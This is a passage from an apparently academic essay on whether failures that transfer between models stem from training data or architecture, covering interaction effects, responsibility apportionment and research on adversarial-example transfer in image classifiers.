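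Differences between such models are just as hard to interpret. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (2026) compares two ways of reading a protein's structure out of protein language models, across five architectures. One method works better on models trained to fill in gaps in a sequence, while both fail on models trained to predict the next piece. The training objective is the obvious explanation, but model family, year of release and training data vary with it. Because there are at least seven correlated variables and only five architectures, the paper does not attribute the pattern to any one variable.

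With another company's model, nobody outside knows which row of the table applies. Let $s_D$ be the probability that its training data share the relevant fault, and $s_A$ the probability that its architecture does. If a shared fault carries the failure over with probability 0.8, and the failure otherwise appears with probability 0.1, the likelihood ratio of D to A is

$$\frac{0.1+0.7\,s_D}{0.1+0.7\,s_A}.$$

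For two transformers trained largely on web text, both probabilities might be 0.9, which makes the ratio 1. If $s_D$ is only 0.7, because one company may have cleaned its data, the ratio is 0.81 and transfer is slight evidence for an architecture cause. Treating transfer between such models as evidence for a data cause assumes that companies share more of their data than of their architecture, which is far from obvious for today's language models.

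Some shared causes of failure are part of the test, so no comparison in the table can remove them. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave a pool of models the same 79 graduate-level science questions in two formats. In multiple-choice form, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without the answer options, every model failed the same ten questions (12.7%). The training data and architectures were the same in both formats, so neither can explain the change by itself. Guessing probably explains part of it, since in a large pool some model will usually pick the right option by luck.

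### When a failure needs both the data and the architecture

So far we have assumed that exactly one cause is true, which is often wrong. Suppose researchers train two architectures on two datasets, with several seeds for each combination, and measure how often the models fail on a fixed set of inputs. The failure rates in both tables are invented. In the first table, only the data affect the failure rate.

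| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture 1 | 60% | 10% |
| Architecture 2 | 60% | 10% |

In the second, the failure needs both Dataset 1 and Architecture 1. Statisticians call this an *interaction*.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture 1 | 60% | 10% |
| Architecture 2 | 10% | 10% |

For the model in the top left of the second table, changing either the data or the architecture lowers the failure rate by 50 points, from 60% to 10%. The two reductions add up to 100 points, which is more than the original rate. Since either change would work, neither the data nor the architecture can be singled out as the cause, though one is usually easier to change.

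The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this argument about genes and environment in 1974. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, Lewontin (2006, a reprint) says that people confuse choosing between alternative causes with dividing up an outcome between causes that work together. When two workers each lay part of a wall, a count of bricks shows fairly how much each one did. But when one worker only prepares the mortar that the other uses, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick is a meaningless way to divide the credit.

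A common response to this problem is to ask how much of the variation between cases each factor accounts for. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on the mix of cases, as the second table illustrates. In a pool where nine-tenths of the models have Architecture 1 and the datasets are evenly split, the dataset accounts for about 82% of the variance in failure rates and the architecture for 9%, with the rest due to the interaction. If instead nine-tenths of the models use Dataset 1 and the architectures are evenly split, the two figures swap, even though the failure arises in the same way. A survey of released models, most of which are transformers, could therefore attribute most of the variation to data because the architectures vary little.

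Statisticians have nevertheless worked out ways to divide responsibility. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses lung cancer figures in which the risk is 0.12% with neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer and the four groups do not otherwise differ, then about 85% of the cancers among people with both exposures would not have happened without smoking, and about 79% would not have happened without asbestos. These shares add up to 164% because many of the cancers depended on both exposures and are counted twice.

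To get shares that add up to 100%, Luo and colleagues use a rule that gives full responsibility to a factor that acted alone and half to each when both played a part. Under this rule, smoking gets 51.77%, asbestos 45.57%, and the background risk the remaining 2.66%. The same rule applied to the invented interaction gives 42% to the dataset, 42% to the architecture and 17% to the background. But a different rule would give a different split from the same four rates, and courts do use different rules. Luo and colleagues cite a British case in which the court assigned full responsibility to exposure at work that had raised the risk of disease by only about 18%.

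An interaction also makes the earlier calculation misleading. If the failure needs both causes, changing either the architecture or the data removes it. Starting from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, these two results leave D and A tied at 0.47, which wrongly suggests that only one of them is the cause and that more tests might show which. Adding "needs both" as a fourth hypothesis fixes this. If it starts at 0.1, with D and A at 0.35 each and O at 0.2, and gives each result a probability of 0.9, it ends up the most likely of the four at 0.38.

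If the data and the architecture are each enough to produce the failure, it persists when only one of them is changed, and the three-way calculation wrongly assigns it to O. Detecting this mistake requires the fourth cell, in which both are changed.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran all four cells of such a table for language models. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of instructions, with three seeds per combination, and scored every resulting model on 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number in the question influence an estimate. Scores should be similar among models with the same instructions if the biases came from the instructions, or among models with the same pretrained base if they came from pretraining. A mixture of the two patterns would suggest that pretraining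 and instructions interact.

The models grouped mainly by pretrained base. On a measure where 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping by base scored 0.104, grouping by instructions 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. The groups are loose, but Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned gave a similar result. This is decent evidence that the instructions are not the main source. It doesn't separate a data cause from an architecture cause, because OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and pretraining data.

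A table with all four cells is often unavailable. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, gives a sensible procedure for such cases. Engineers replay a failure while varying the model, its instructions and its tools one at a time, where feasible. If they can't isolate a cause, they leave the case labelled "multi-cause or unknown".

### How the choice of failures and models distorts the evidence

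Researchers often collect failures because several models share them. *CausalT5k* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning, has 42 "stubborn" cases that at least four of six models failed. If one of the six fails such a case, at least three of the other five must also fail it. The transfer rate is therefore at least 60% whatever the cause, so this overlap is not evidence for a data cause. The subject matter of the cases may still be informative. Thirty-three of the 42 concern history, which would be worth explaining if history makes up a much smaller share of the whole benchmark. To measure transfer fairly, researchers would have to test models that were not used to choose the cases.

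Filtering test questions with a single model also causes problems. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed questions from existing test sets if simple classifiers could answer them from one model's internal representations. They repeated this with 18 different models as the filter. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, so the difficulty transferred to all of them.

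However, the remaining questions included a disproportionate number on which the human annotators had disagreed. Some of the transfer may therefore come from the test rather than the training data, although disagreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Phang and colleagues also found that the drop was much larger for models built on the same pretrained model as the filter, so failures chosen this way overstate how badly those models perform in general.

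Some of the failures found on one model are due to chance. Suppose a model fails on 100 inputs, a copy trained from a new seed fails on 60 of them, and a new architecture fails on 55 of them. Changing the seed alone removed 40 failures, so only about five of the 45 removed with the new architecture can be attributed to the architecture itself.

A new architecture that is weaker overall makes a shared failure look like stronger evidence for a data cause than it is. It fails on many inputs for unrelated reasons, and the first model will also have failed on some of them. In the example with invented numbers, suppose the new architecture has an extra, unrelated 50% chance of failing on any input. The probability of transfer rises from 0.8 to 0.9 under D and from 0.1 to 0.55 under A, so the likelihood ratio falls from 8 to about 1.6. Researchers can check for this by measuring how often the weaker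 model fails on similar inputs that the first model gets right.

A failure's disappearance in a new architecture is strong evidence that the old architecture caused it only if a data cause would produce the failure in most training runs. The probabilities used above assume this, and they make a disappearance 4.5 times as likely under A as under D. If new seeds of the *original* model repeat the failure only 30% of the time, a new architecture trained on the same data would probably avoid it even if the data were at fault, and the ratio falls to about 1.3.

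There is some reason to expect data causes to be this unreliable. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, trained 20 image classifiers with one architecture, each on 45,000 images drawn at random from the same collection, and compared the patterns the models learned. The more images contained a pattern, the more models learned it, and pairs of models that shared many patterns tended to make the same mistakes. This is only a correlation, and the training images varied along with the seeds. Still, it suggests that a failure due to a common pattern in the data will transfer widely, while one due to a rare pattern may appear in only a few models, even when all the models have the same architecture.

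Changes to the training data need the same check. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models prefer stereotyped sentences to otherwise similar ones. Keeping only the top-rated tenth of the documents raised this preference by 3.70 percentage points for one collection of text and lowered it by 1.85 points for another. These results suggest that the filter's effect depends on the text, but each figure compares single training runs. Among ten runs of a smaller model that differed only in seed, the standard deviation was 1.21 points. Two runs of the same recipe would often differ by nearly 1.85 points, so the filter may not have lowered the preference at all.

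## Adversarial examples as evidence of patterns in the training data

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Researchers can make thousands of them and know exactly what changed in each one, so their transfer is easier to study than that of accidental failures. Researchers have also tested whether the changes that fool several networks correspond to anything in the training data.

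To make an adversarial example, a computer program starts from an image that a network classifies correctly and searches for a small change that produces a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, defined the task as finding the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that makes the network $f$ output a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,$$

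where $\|r\|_2$ is the overall size of the change. They managed this for every image they tried, usually with changes too small for a person to notice. In one set of examples, a network called every altered photograph an ostrich.

To measure transfer, researchers feed adversarial examples made against one network (the source) to another (the target) and count the errors. This count can mislead, because the target may misclassify some of the images even without the alteration. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) therefore counts only images that both networks classify correctly before the alteration. It also records which wrong answer the target gives. If the source labels an altered image of a cat "dog", the target may still answer "cat", make the same mistake, or give a different wrong answer such as "frog".

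The same wrong answer from two networks is better evidence of a common cause than different wrong answers, because an alteration that simply spoils the image is less likely to produce a match. Most of the transferred errors that Waseda and colleagues found were matches. But even when two networks had the same architecture and starting weights, about 20% of the examples made with one kind of attack on one dataset produced different mistakes.

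### Networks trained on separate halves of the data

Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits with 60,000 training examples. They first compared networks trained on the same images with different settings. Two of these networks had two layers between input and output, with 100 units per layer in one and 200 in the other. Examples made against the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, and those made against the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. The direction of the change matters more than its size, because random noise somewhat larger on average than the adversarial changes caused no errors in either network, and noise about five times as large as those changes caused errors on only 4.3% to 5% of the images.

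The same experiment shows why raw error rates can mislead. One target, a very simple classifier, misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training images. It misclassified nearly the same share, 21.1%, of the examples made against the 100-unit network, so this result is no evidence of transfer.

In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the training images into two halves of 30,000. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on the first half, and a third network on the second half with the same layer sizes as one of the first two. The table gives each network's error rate on adversarial examples made against each of the others. The last column gives the error rates on the same examples with the change enlarged from an average of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

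| How the two networks differ | Smallest change | Enlarged change |
|---|---|---|
| Layer sizes only | 26.2% and 6.3% | 98% and 96% |
| Half of the data only | 5.9% and 8.2% | 43% and 27% |
| Layer sizes and half of the data | 5.1% and 8.2% | 22% and 50% |
| Random noise, for comparison | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

Random noise barely raised the error rate, since the networks already got 2.0% to 2.1% of unaltered test images wrong. The enlarged examples fooled networks trained on the other half at least about ten times as often as noise did. The two networks had no training images in common, so quirks of one particular sample of digits can't explain this.

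Those quirks do seem to matter, though. Transfer of the enlarged examples was nearly complete between networks trained on the same half and averaged about 36% between networks trained on different halves, whether or not the layer sizes also differed. This suggests that the data matter more than the architecture, but the experiment was small. Only one network learned from the second half, so its own peculiarities could account for part of the drop. The architectures also differed only in layer size, which is a much smaller difference than between a convolutional network and a transformer.

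Networks trained on disjoint samples can still share weaknesses for two reasons. Both halves came from the same collection, so any pattern common in handwritten digits generally would appear in both. The networks also had the same type of unit, objective and optimiser. A weakness caused by any of these would transfer between the networks just as one caused by a pattern in the digits would.

### Nearly linear networks with similar weights

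Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation that involves both the networks and the data. They begin with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose that there are $n$ pixels, that the weights have an average size of $m$, and that an attacker may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. If every change goes in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by

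$$\varepsilon m n.$$

This total grows with the number of pixels, even though no single pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $m = 0.1$ the score would rise by 7.84. Random noise of the same size is much less harmful because its changes go in random directions and most of their effects cancel. With weights of equal size, the total would typically be $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, or 0.28, which is 28 times smaller.

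Neural networks are not linear overall, but developers tend to choose designs that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest that the same argument applies approximately to these networks. They explain transfer by supposing that different networks resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier has similar weights when trained on different samples of the data, so a change that fools one network also tends to fool the others.

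Their results with different seeds fit this explanation. They trained twelve networks that differed only in their seeds and combined the networks' answers. The combination had an error rate of 87.9% on examples made against only one of the networks, and 91.1% on examples made against all twelve. The vulnerability was evidently not specific to a single training run. However, the permitted changes were large, at up to a quarter of the range from black to white.

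They also tested the explanation with three kinds of network trained on MNIST. They took examples that fooled a deep *maxout* network, which is built from linear pieces, and tried them on two other networks. One was a *softmax* network with a single linear layer. The other was an *RBF* network, which is far from linear because its units respond strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern. The softmax network gave the same wrong answer as the maxout network on 54.6% of these examples, and the RBF network did so on 16.0%.

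Much of this gap arises because the RBF network made fewer mistakes, with an implied error rate of about 29% compared with about 65% for the softmax network. On examples that the maxout network also got wrong, the softmax network gave the same wrong answer as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. The linear explanation predicts the softmax network's higher agreement. The RBF network's 54.3% is still well above the 11% expected if wrong answers were spread evenly over the nine other digits. The RBF network also agreed with the softmax network 53.6% of the time, from which Goodfellow and colleagues infer that the RBF network is partly linear too. But some digits look alike, and an altered 4 may be closer to a 9 than to a 0 by almost any measure, so quite different classifiers could agree on that wrong answer without being linear.

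If the linear explanation is right, the data determine which changes fool the networks, and near-linearity lets small changes add up to a large effect. Transfer between the maxout and softmax networks would then not be evidence against an architecture cause, because both are nearly linear despite their very different designs. Making a network less linear does seem to help. The RBF network was wrong on 55.4% of the examples made against it, compared with 99.9% for the softmax network, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 79.3%. However, RBF networks do not generalise very well, and attempts to train deeper ones gave poor results.

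There are also reasons to doubt that linearity is the main cause. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that less linear classifiers are not generally more robust, and that some adversarial examples exploit parts of a network that are not locally linear.

### Useful patterns that people do not notice

Ilyas and colleagues propose that the changes that fool a network consist of real patterns in the data. A network that learns to tell cats from dogs will use any pattern that helps, including some that people can't see. An attacker can reverse such a pattern without visibly changing the picture.

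To make this precise, they define a *feature* as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For a task with two classes, let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label, so that for some $\rho>0$

$$E[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho.$$

It is *robust* if it remains useful when an attacker makes the worst permitted change $\delta$ to every image, so that for some $\gamma>0$

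$$E\!\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma.$$

A *non-robust feature* is useful on ordinary images but not robust. Suppose one feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the label, and an attacker can lower this by at most 0.1. This feature is robust because a correlation of at least 0.8 remains. If an attacker can lower another feature's correlation from 0.3 to −0.2, that feature is non-robust because it then points to the wrong class. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds, since both improve accuracy.

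Ilyas and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained an ordinary network, altered each training image slightly until the network assigned it to the next class on the list, and relabeled the image with that class. For example, they labeled the altered birds "cat". To a person, every picture in the resulting training set looks unchanged and has the wrong label.

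They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the new network had learned only from visible shapes, it would have called birds cats and got almost everything wrong. It was right on 43.7% of the test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. On only 16.2% did it give the label that its training set had paired with the visible shapes. The new network must have learned mainly from the tiny alterations, and what it learned was useful for recognising unaltered photographs. The same experiment on larger photographs in nine classes gave an accuracy of 64.4%.

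When the new label was chosen at random for each image, accuracy was higher, at 63.3% for CIFAR-10. This version is weaker evidence because, as Gabriel Goh pointed out in a comment on the paper, an attack may add a slight trace of a *robust* feature of the new class, and a network could learn from that. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they designed the fixed relabeling to deal with this problem. With fixed relabeling, the robust features point to the wrong answer, so learning them lowers accuracy.

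A further control used a source network that had undergone *adversarial training*, meaning it was trained on adversarial examples so that it relied less on non-robust features. A new network trained on the relabeled images from this source classified only 5.8% of ordinary test images correctly and gave the answer that matched the visible shapes on 65.5%. The original result therefore depends on patterns that ordinary networks use but more robust ones mostly don't.

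Good accuracy on ordinary photographs is much better evidence for a data cause than transfer alone. Transfer is about equally likely whether the networks share a fault or a pattern from the data, but good accuracy on ordinary photographs is very unlikely unless the alterations resemble something in real images. Suppose all these networks had a common fault that a faint grid of dots could trigger, and that the grid had nothing to do with real photographs. Attacks that added the grid would transfer, and a network trained on the relabeled images could learn that the grid means "cat". But that network would do badly on ordinary pictures of cats, because they don't contain the grid.

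#### Knowledge that leaks from the first network

A trained network supplied the labels in this experiment, and *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) argues that the new network may simply have recovered what the first one had learned. To demonstrate this, Wallace briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, kept only the training images it got wrong, and labeled these unaltered images with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these 18,768 errors classified 49.7% of ordinary test images correctly. In another demonstration, a network trained on pictures of clothing, with labels supplied by a digit classifier, learned to recognise digits with 91.04% accuracy.

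So a network can learn a lot from another network's mistakes, even without adversarial changes. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this kind of learning is what they had in mind. If a network associates green backgrounds with frogs and therefore labels a horse on grass "frog", a new network can learn the association from that label. The association is useful because it holds in real photographs. This seems right to me about the data, since a new network could not recover useful knowledge if the first had learned none. But Wallace's result means that learning from errors is not in itself evidence of *non-robust* features, because the network may be learning plainly visible ones, such as a green background. The fixed relabeling does provide that evidence, because the alterations were tiny and relying on the visible features would have led to the wrong answer.

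### Architectures that learn different patterns

Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on the relabeled CIFAR-10 images, all of which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50. Architectures that did better on ordinary test images after this training were also, when trained normally, fooled more often by attacks made against the original ResNet-50. VGG-16, another convolutional design, scored lowest on both measures. The relationship also held when an attack counted as successful only if the network gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer.

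This links transfer to the patterns in the relabeled images, but those patterns can't be the whole explanation, because attacks transfer to some architectures more than others. The differences suggest that an attack transfers when the data contains the pattern and the target's architecture tends to learn it. Engstrom and colleagues deny having claimed that adversarial examples are "purely a result of the dataset", and say that perhaps only certain architectures can learn some of the features responsible. The evidence comes from just five architectures, one of them the same as the source. It also doesn't suggest that VGG-16 is safer, since attacks made directly against VGG-16 could exploit other patterns that it learns more readily.

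Waseda and colleagues use a similar idea to explain why two networks sometimes make different mistakes on the same altered image. An altered image of a cat may contain faint patterns typical of both dogs and frogs. If one network relies more on the dog pattern and the other on the frog pattern, they will give different wrong answers even though both patterns come from the training data. A test that attributes failures to the data only when the networks make the same mistake would therefore miss some failures with a data cause.

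### Changing the data or the training

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt each training image to keep the features that an adversarially trained network used and to make other features useless for predicting the label. They then trained a network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way. The table gives accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images before and after attacks of two sizes.

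| Training | Unaltered images | Smaller attack | Larger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original data | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, filtered data | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial training, original data | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Filtering the data made the network much more robust, so the vulnerability is at least partly caused by the data. Adversarial training on the original data reduced the vulnerability even more. That data still contained the non-robust features, but the network relied on them less because the objective had changed. The vulnerability therefore seems to require both non-robust features in the data and an objective that rewards using them, and changing either one reduces it. This is an interaction like the one in the earlier example, except that the second cause is the training procedure rather than the architecture.

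Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with a different limit on the size of each pixel's change. Their measurements suggest that the filtered images still contained non-robust features and that ordinary training picked them up again. Against weak attacks, a network trained on filtered data was right 42.2% of the time, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. Against stronger attacks it was right only 2.0% of the time, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

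Transfer also depends on the training procedure, even when the architecture is the same. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to be robust. Across seven attack methods, examples made against the ordinary network fooled the robust one at most 2.2% of the time. Examples made against the robust network fooled the ordinary one at most 6.4% of the time, partly because the attacks often failed even against the robust network. There is also evidence that features useful under one training objective can be much less useful under others.

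### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that not all adversarial examples exploit useful features. Nakkiran searched for changes that fool one network while ten others, with the same architecture but different starting weights, still answer correctly. With one common limit on the size of the change, these examples succeeded against the intended network 99.3% of the time, about as often as ordinary attacks. But they led a newly trained network to the same wrong answer only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary attacks. With another common limit, the transfer rates were 0.8% and 52.1%.

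Adversarial examples chosen so that they do not fool ten networks also do not fool an eleventh, as expected. When the relabeling experiment was repeated with these examples, the network trained on them classified only 2.8% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 33.2% when the training images came from ordinary attacks. It gave the answer that matched the visible shapes 70.8% of the time. The alterations contained almost nothing useful for recognising real photographs, so the network learned from the shapes instead. This also answers a stronger version of Wallace's objection, that any sufficiently large set of the first network's answers is enough to recover its knowledge. The first network's answers matched the labels here too, but the new network did not recover that knowledge.

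Engstrom and colleagues accept the result and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also think the result strengthens the link between transfer and useful features, since the examples that do not transfer are the ones from which a new network learns nothing useful. When they added Nakkiran's images to their comparison of the five architectures, the outcome fell close to the existing trend.

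Together, the two sets of experiments show that there are at least two kinds of adversarial example. Those that exploit patterns that really predict the label tend to transfer between models, while those that exploit faults of a single trained network tend not to. Transfer is therefore fairly good evidence that an adversarial example on image classifiers like these involves a pattern from the data. It doesn't rule out a role for the architecture, because the network must also have learned the pattern.

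Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can invent another that matches it on all real images but changes completely when an image changes slightly, so every dataset has non-robust features by definition. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits some artificial features. They answer that if attacks exploited only these features, a network trained on the relabeled images would not do well on ordinary ones. I think this is a good answer, and it means the case for a data cause rests more on the relabeling experiment than on the definition.

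#### Faults that still come from the data

Even a fault found in only one network can come from the training data. In Nakkiran's example, each image is entirely black or entirely white, apart from a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is 1, a simple linear rule would still classify the images correctly after changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But when a network had learned 10,000 such images almost perfectly, including the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel were enough to reverse its answer on nearly all test images.

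Nakkiran argues that these images contain no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. The network became vulnerable because it adjusted its decision rule to fit individual mislabeled images. The same architecture does not become vulnerable when the labels are correct, so the failure has a data cause in the sense used here. Stopping training after one pass through the data also prevents the failure, so the length of training is another cause. Whether adversarial examples are "features" or "bugs" is therefore a separate question from whether they are caused by data or architecture. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, is another possible source of such faults.

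#### How common each kind is

Crawford and colleagues estimated how often ordinary attacks exploit each kind of weakness. For every network they attacked, they trained four more with the same architecture and data but different seeds, then measured how much each altered image changed the outputs of those four. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means a change as large as the typical difference between real images of the two classes. They treat a score near 0 as a sign that the attack exploited a flaw specific to the attacked network.

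The proportion depends strongly on the size of the attack. When each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of its range, 64.3% of the successful examples scored below 0.1. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Small attacks thus mostly find faults specific to one network, while larger ones find patterns that the other networks also use. This helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues found much more transfer when they made larger changes to their images.

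Crawford and colleagues also repeated the test with a variant of the optimiser that favours solutions where small changes to the weights make little difference. At 3/255, the share of successful examples scoring below 0.1 fell from 39.6% to 16.2%. Altering the patterns that all the networks used still took the same average change, so the variant seems to have removed faults of individual networks without making the useful features more robust.

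However, the four comparison networks differ from the attacked network only in their seeds, so a high score rules out a quirk of one training run as the cause but doesn't separate a data cause from an architecture cause. Crawford and colleagues confirmed that examples chosen not to transfer are nearly useless as training data. In their version of the relabeling experiment, training on these examples gave 7.8% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 33.4% for ordinary attacks. This difference supports a data cause for many of the examples that transfer.

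## Other conditions on which adversarial transfer depends

Models trained on the same data often share adversarial examples, as one might expect if transferable examples exploit patterns in that data. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) made some without attacking a model at all. They took the MNIST images of 3s and 7s, calculated the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, and shifted every image a fixed distance along this difference towards the other digit. People can still read the shifted digits easily, but all four kinds of classifier they tested did much worse on them.

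| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

Any linear or quadratic classifier that is accurate on this task is provably vulnerable to the shift. The proof does not cover the convolutional network, which lost the least accuracy, so even here the damage from one pattern in the data depends on the architecture.

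Tramèr and colleagues also studied why attacks on one trained network fool another. A classifier's *decision boundary* is the surface where its answer changes from one class to another. For two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the overall size of the change needed to move an image across the first network's boundary was 1.64 on average. In the same direction, the second network's boundary was only 0.32 away from the first. An attack of size 5 usually goes well past both, which helps explain why larger changes transfer more often.

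### The same images, different features

Boundaries can be farther apart than this, even for models trained on identical images. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this with a linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixel values, and a quadratic one, which adds up weighted products of pairs of pixels. Both distinguished ordinary 3s from 7s with over 98% accuracy, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time.

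Tramèr and colleagues then changed two pixels in the centre of every image and retrained both classifiers. In 3s, one pixel was positive and the other negative. In 7s, both pixels had the same sign. This is called an XOR pattern, after the logical operation "one or the other but not both".

Suppose the two pixels, $a$ and $b$, are each either $+1$ or $-1$. A linear classifier can use them only through a weighted sum, $w_1a+w_2b$, which is $\pm(w_1-w_2)$ for a 3 and $\pm(w_1+w_2)$ for a 7. No threshold puts both values for 3s on one side and both values for 7s on the other, so the linear classifier has to rely on the strokes of the digit. But the product $ab$ is $-1$ for every 3 and $+1$ for every 7. A quadratic classifier can give this product a large weight, and training leads it to do so because the product predicts the digit perfectly.

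Small changes still fooled each classifier, but neither attack transferred to the other classifier. An ordinary attack on the linear classifier alters many pixels slightly but leaves the signs of $a$ and $b$ unchanged, so the quadratic classifier still gives the right answer. Reversing the sign of one centre pixel reverses the sign of the product $ab$ and fools the quadratic classifier, but the linear classifier hardly uses that pixel. Fooling both classifiers required making both changes at once.

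The quadratic classifier's new weakness has a data cause, because it would not exist without the added pixels. It also has an architecture cause, because a linear classifier trained on the same images does not have it. Someone who saw only that the attack did not transfer might blame the architecture and overlook the pixels. The dataset was artificial, though, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether real datasets have the same effect.

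### Convolutional networks and transformers

Comparing convolutional networks with vision transformers is a more realistic test. A convolutional network scans an image with small filters, while a vision transformer divides it into patches and combines information from patches that may be far apart. *NAT* (2025) describes an attack on the convolutional network VGG-16. With one attempt per image, the attack fooled 16 convolutional networks 84.0% of the time on average, hybrids of the two designs 53.6% of the time, and seven transformers only 25.0% of the time. Forty attempts per image raised the rate for transformers to 53.5%.

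*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) compares many attack methods on the same eight networks, four convolutional and four transformers. The table gives average success rates for five of these methods, excluding the network under attack.

| Network under attack | Method | Other convolutional networks | Other transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | SGM | 65% | 34% |
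| ResNet-50 | BPA | 92% | 58% |
| ResNet-50, after further training | DRA | 97% | 82% |
| ViT (transformer) | SAPR | 63% | 63% |
| ViT | TGR | 69% | 69% |

Attacks on ResNet-50 transferred better to other convolutional networks than to transformers, but attacks on ViT transferred about equally well to both. With another method, ATA, examples made against ViT fooled the convolutional networks about 51% of the time and the other transformers about 12%. So the transfer rate between two families can depend heavily on which family the attack was made against. Perhaps convolutional networks also use most of the patterns that fool ViT, while ViT does not use many of the patterns that fool ResNet-50. Or the convolutional networks in this comparison may be easier to fool.

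Transfer also depends on the attack method. SGM and BPA both use an unmodified ResNet-50 and differ only in how they calculate which way to change the image, yet the transfer rate to transformers is 34% with SGM and 58% with BPA. DRA first trains ResNet-50 further, so that the image changes calculated from it follow the distribution of real images more closely, and the rate reaches 82%. The difference between the architectures evidently does not set a fixed limit on transfer, so a low rate may mean that the attack missed a weakness the two networks share.

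These figures do not show how much of the remaining gap is due to architecture, because developers usually train transformers with different recipes from convolutional networks, and sometimes on more data.

There is other evidence that how the attacked network was trained matters. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, found that adversarially trained classifiers are better sources of transferable examples than ordinary ones. They suggest that many non-robust features are small parts of visible patterns, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than unrelated quirks of the dataset. To test this, they trained a network on relabeled images like those of Ilyas and colleagues, in which the visible features pointed to the wrong class. They then tested it on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. In a nine-class task, it was right on 22% to 25% of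 these images, compared with 11% for guessing. The effect was modest, but the network should have scored below 11% if the two kinds of feature were unconnected.

A robust source may help only when the attack is strong enough to fool the source itself. This could explain the apparent conflict between the finding about sources and the earlier comparison of two ResNet-50s, in which attacks on the robust network often failed to fool that network and rarely fooled the ordinary one.

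### The training objective

The training objective can prevent transfer even when the images and the architecture stay the same. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares four objectives. In *supervised* learning, a network learns to predict each image's label. The other three objectives do not use labels. *Contrastive* learning trains a network to produce similar internal representations for two altered copies of one image and different ones for different images. *Masked-image* models learn to fill in hidden patches, and *diffusion* models learn to remove noise.

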